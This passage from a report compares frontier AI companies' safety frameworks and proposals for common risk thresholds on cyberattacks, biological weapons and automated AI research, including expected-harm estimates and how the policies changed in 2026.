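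- SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The study discloses this.
- The assessment predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

### Harmonizing upward

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. This score, which they call the "peer ceiling", was 51%, almost three times the median. The table compares the peer ceiling with the median in each of the study's four areas.

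| Area | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The 51% figure is a reason to doubt that a common standard must settle for the minimum that everyone already accepts. Standard-setters could instead start from the strongest version of each component. Every provision behind the figure comes from a policy that some company has published, which makes it harder for the others to call such a promise impossible.

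A common standard could draw on companies besides the leading developers. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. G42 has a dedicated committee for managing AI risk, and Nvidia commits to regular safety drills. The standard could also include Anthropic's procedure for staff to report violations anonymously and OpenAI's account of how it brings out a model's full abilities.

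A common standard might also keep safety standards from falling across the industry by measuring risk against a fixed level. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies instead measure their models' risks relative to competitors' models. If one company releases a riskier model, the others can then treat a similar model of their own as adding little risk.

Nobody has shown that one company could carry out all of the best provisions together. Stelling and colleagues warn that a practice may work at one company but not at another, and that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them. G42's audits and Nvidia's drills might be harder to maintain at a company that releases a powerful new model every few months.

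The scope for improvement also varies by area. Companies can borrow risk committees and audits from banking or aviation, which may explain why the best governance provisions score so highly. In risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting and justifying thresholds, even the best provisions combined score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. A standard built from the best current policies could therefore improve oversight considerably, but common thresholds would need work that no company has yet published.

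## What the differences are taken to show about a common standard

Researchers outside the companies have begun to work on common thresholds. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) cite METR's counts of shared elements and its warning that each policy is distinct, and treat the differences as a reason for harmonization. But the same differences could suggest that companies need the freedom to choose their own thresholds.

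### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom. When nobody can compare two companies' thresholds, both can claim to meet similar commitments, even if one has chosen a threshold that its models are much less likely to reach. That company can release models sooner and with fewer safeguards, which pressures its competitors to do the same.

Anterola and colleagues do not document a company that weakened a threshold for this reason, but they show that companies recognise the underlying problem. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that its framework would reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

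Their remedy is a minimum threshold for each risk, with a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Any company could set a stricter threshold. Outsiders could use the measurements to compare companies even without enforcement, but enforcing the minimum would require a body that can audit and penalise companies. SB 53 does not provide this, because it holds each company only to its own framework.

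METR's counts for twelve companies are mostly background to this argument. The detailed comparison covers only three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and three risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research).

### Thresholds for cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can automate either whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks that the additional expected harm is severe. Anterola and colleagues judge that the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm. However, OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much damage would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if, for instance, defenders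 could block most of the attacks it automated.

OpenAI also has a Critical threshold for models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent at the other two companies. Anthropic had not set a cyber threshold in 2025, and it dropped the category in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has no cyber threshold.

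To put such different thresholds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues use expected harm, the average damage to expect in a year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attack small companies 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A new model then increases the number of attacks to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, which adds $8 million and raises the expected harm to $18 million. If offering the model only to vetted customers prevented nine-tenths of the extra harm, the model would add $0.8 million. The same model might therefore be acceptable with restricted access but not with public access.

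Anterola and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They took an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divided it among ten kinds of attack. They then estimated how many extra attacks the model would prompt and how many of those would succeed. The table shows the extra harm per year. Its ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the total cost of cybercrime, which could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

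| Access to the model | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access through the developer | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

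These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, including the effects of restricting access, for which they cite no evidence. They also assumed that AI does not help defenders. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, where they think AI defences are most mature. If those defences cancelled out that entire share, about $18 billion would remain.

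The result for public access is still well above $1 billion, the reference point that Anterola and colleagues take from SB 53, although the law applies that figure to a single incident and not to a year of small crimes. The calculation is less useful for deciding where to set a threshold, because by the same method a model that could not complete a single simulated network intrusion would still add about $50 billion.

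Their proposed minimum is based on a test instead. A model would reach it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The budget has to be fixed because models get further when they can use more tokens. None of the models they list completed the whole attack before April 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten.

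To keep one lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This safeguard does not work as written, because with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts fail. A usable standard would need a stricter rule, such as a minimum number of successes.

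The two April models show what a common minimum might change. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a trusted access programme. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The proposed minimum would have required stronger safeguards from both companies. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations anyway, so it was hardly less cautious than OpenAI. The case is better evidence that a gap in a policy leaves the decision to the company than that a race to the bottom has begun.

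### Biological weapons and automated AI research

Anterola and colleagues think the three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons have the same general meaning, though their baselines differ. The researchers could not turn that meaning into a common minimum because there is too little evidence.

They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. If any essential stage is very likely to fail, so is the whole attack, even if AI helps a lot with the others. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for experts. Researchers know much less about how much models help with the physical stages, such as obtaining materials and delivering a weapon.

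Anthropic's own trials come closest to covering the whole process. Help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and outsiders cannot repeat them. Researchers can check estimates for cyberattacks against records of real ones, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that almost no such records exist.

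Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe the minimum they would like to see. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage. The model would reach the threshold if it raised the overall chance of success enough, perhaps by doubling it, and most of that increase came from the physical and practical stages. Nobody has yet produced those estimates.

Their proposal for automated AI research is more workable. A model would reach the minimum if a company's AI progress, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks, had been at least five times as fast as its past trend for at least three months.

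The proposal is meant to accommodate three companies' thresholds. OpenAI's requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's requires progress at double the normal rate over a year. Anterola and colleagues reconcile the first two by counting the extra progress. Five times the normal pace for three months produces fifteen months' worth of progress, and double the normal pace for a year produces twenty-four months' worth. Each is twelve months' worth more than usual. Google DeepMind refers only to a substantial acceleration, which is vague enough to fit either.

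The thresholds match only for those combinations of speed and time. If automation tripled the pace of progress for a year, a company could cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching the common minimum. Anthropic also counts acceleration it expects, whereas the proposed test counts only acceleration that has already happened.

Mythos Preview illustrates how large the gap could be. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models improved about 2.7 times as fast in the 134 days before its release as they had between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is well below the proposed threshold of five times, so the common minimum would have required nothing. Harmonization is easiest here partly because that threshold is so high.

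### Other things to standardise

A common standard could specify what companies test for and let each company set its own thresholds. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. Testing for the same skills would make companies' results easier to compare. Each company would still decide which skills called for stronger safeguards.

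Pistillo considers the objections that experts understand AI capabilities too poorly to agree on such a list and that standards take too long to write. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually needs about three years. He suggests starting with the parts experts already agree on, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, and letting formal standards bodies extend them. He also says it might be easier to define more precisely the phrases companies already use, such as "meaningfully improved assistance".

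Ziosi and colleagues focus on how companies justify their decisions. They contrast AI policies with aviation, which limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. That limit covers both how severe an event is and how often it may happen, while AI companies' thresholds mostly describe what models can do. Ziosi and colleagues want companies to explain how their thresholds relate to risk, though they do not propose a similar number for AI.

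Ziosi and colleagues also think standards bodies could learn from the companies. Some AI policies use quick tests to decide when a model needs a fuller assessment, a practice that general risk management standards rarely include. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, which the researchers consider too slow for frontier AI.

Neither argument relies much on METR's comparison. Ziosi and colleagues cite the March 2025 edition as background on what the policies share. Pistillo wrote before METR had compared twelve companies, and he cites METR's earlier work for definitions and sample wording.

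### The case for letting policies differ

Companies sell different products and face different risks, as the domain-specific policies that METR found at Cohere and Nvidia show. If a company sells business software and its models are far from the frontier, expensive tests for biological weapons risks might reveal little and could take staff away from problems its customers are more likely to have, such as insecure code.

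Companies also do not yet know how to measure some of the most serious risks, which is Microsoft's reason for preferring flexible, qualitative thresholds. Anthropic found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use the tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

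A standard adopted now might therefore keep poor tests in use. Several companies have used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but Anterola and colleagues rejected it for their proposal because leading models already solve about 93% of it. A threshold can also turn out to be badly worded. In April 2026, Anthropic said that many existing models already met the literal wording of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, and it rewrote the threshold in May. If the wording had been part of an international standard, the correction could have taken years.

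This is a reasonable argument, but METR does not make it, and neither do Anterola and colleagues, Pistillo, or Ziosi and colleagues. Microsoft was explaining its own choice of thresholds, not opposing a common standard.

A minimum standard would answer some of these objections because companies could still differ above the minimum. Cohere could keep its focus on insecure code and discrimination, and Anthropic could keep a stricter threshold for automated research. Regulators could also exempt companies whose models are not capable enough to pose the relevant risks. Anthropic suggests that outside bodies should decide which developers must provide risk analyses, and that these bodies should try to spare smaller developers.

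The measurement problem is harder to avoid, because a minimum standard based on a poor test would not be much use. Companies with better tests would have to run the official one as well, and other companies might run only the official one. The reply is therefore more convincing for cyberattacks, where researchers can run the same simulated attack on every model, than for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues also propose a series of rising cyber thresholds, so the standard could remain useful after most models had passed the lowest.

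### How the policies changed in 2026

In 2026 the three leading companies' policies still followed a similar outline, but their commitments did not clearly become more alike. The case for a formal minimum would be weaker if the policies were converging without one.

Anthropic made the largest change. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Since February, its policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this has not happened yet. It also doubts that one company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND has said its highest security level is not currently possible and would probably require help from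 national security agencies.

Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models, if necessary, in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with similar models can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Shared measurements would make it easier for Anthropic to keep these promises and for outsiders to check them.

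Both sides of the debate can find support in Anthropic's new policy. The company wants countries to harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence they demand, to avoid a race to the bottom. But it now considers fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models. It would prefer developers to argue that their models are safe and outside bodies to judge the arguments.

Anthropic has also kept changing its thresholds. In July it again revised its threshold for automated AI research, saying the idea had proven difficult to put into practice. The revision took effect twelve days before the date on the paper by Anterola and colleagues, which quotes the April wording. Anyone maintaining a common standard would have to keep up with such changes or persuade companies to make fewer of them.

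Google DeepMind made smaller changes. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, starts from what it calls the core components of such frameworks, which suggests that the company sees itself as following a common outline. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement of the previous version to say it was adding "Tracked Capability Levels" for some risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

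In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the foundation of its own approach, and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents, and its own policy does not adopt SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The companies' legal documents could therefore become more alike while the policies that METR compared continue to differ.

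Those differences became more pressing on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Anterola and colleagues had found no equivalent level in Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy, and Anthropic still had no cyber threshold.
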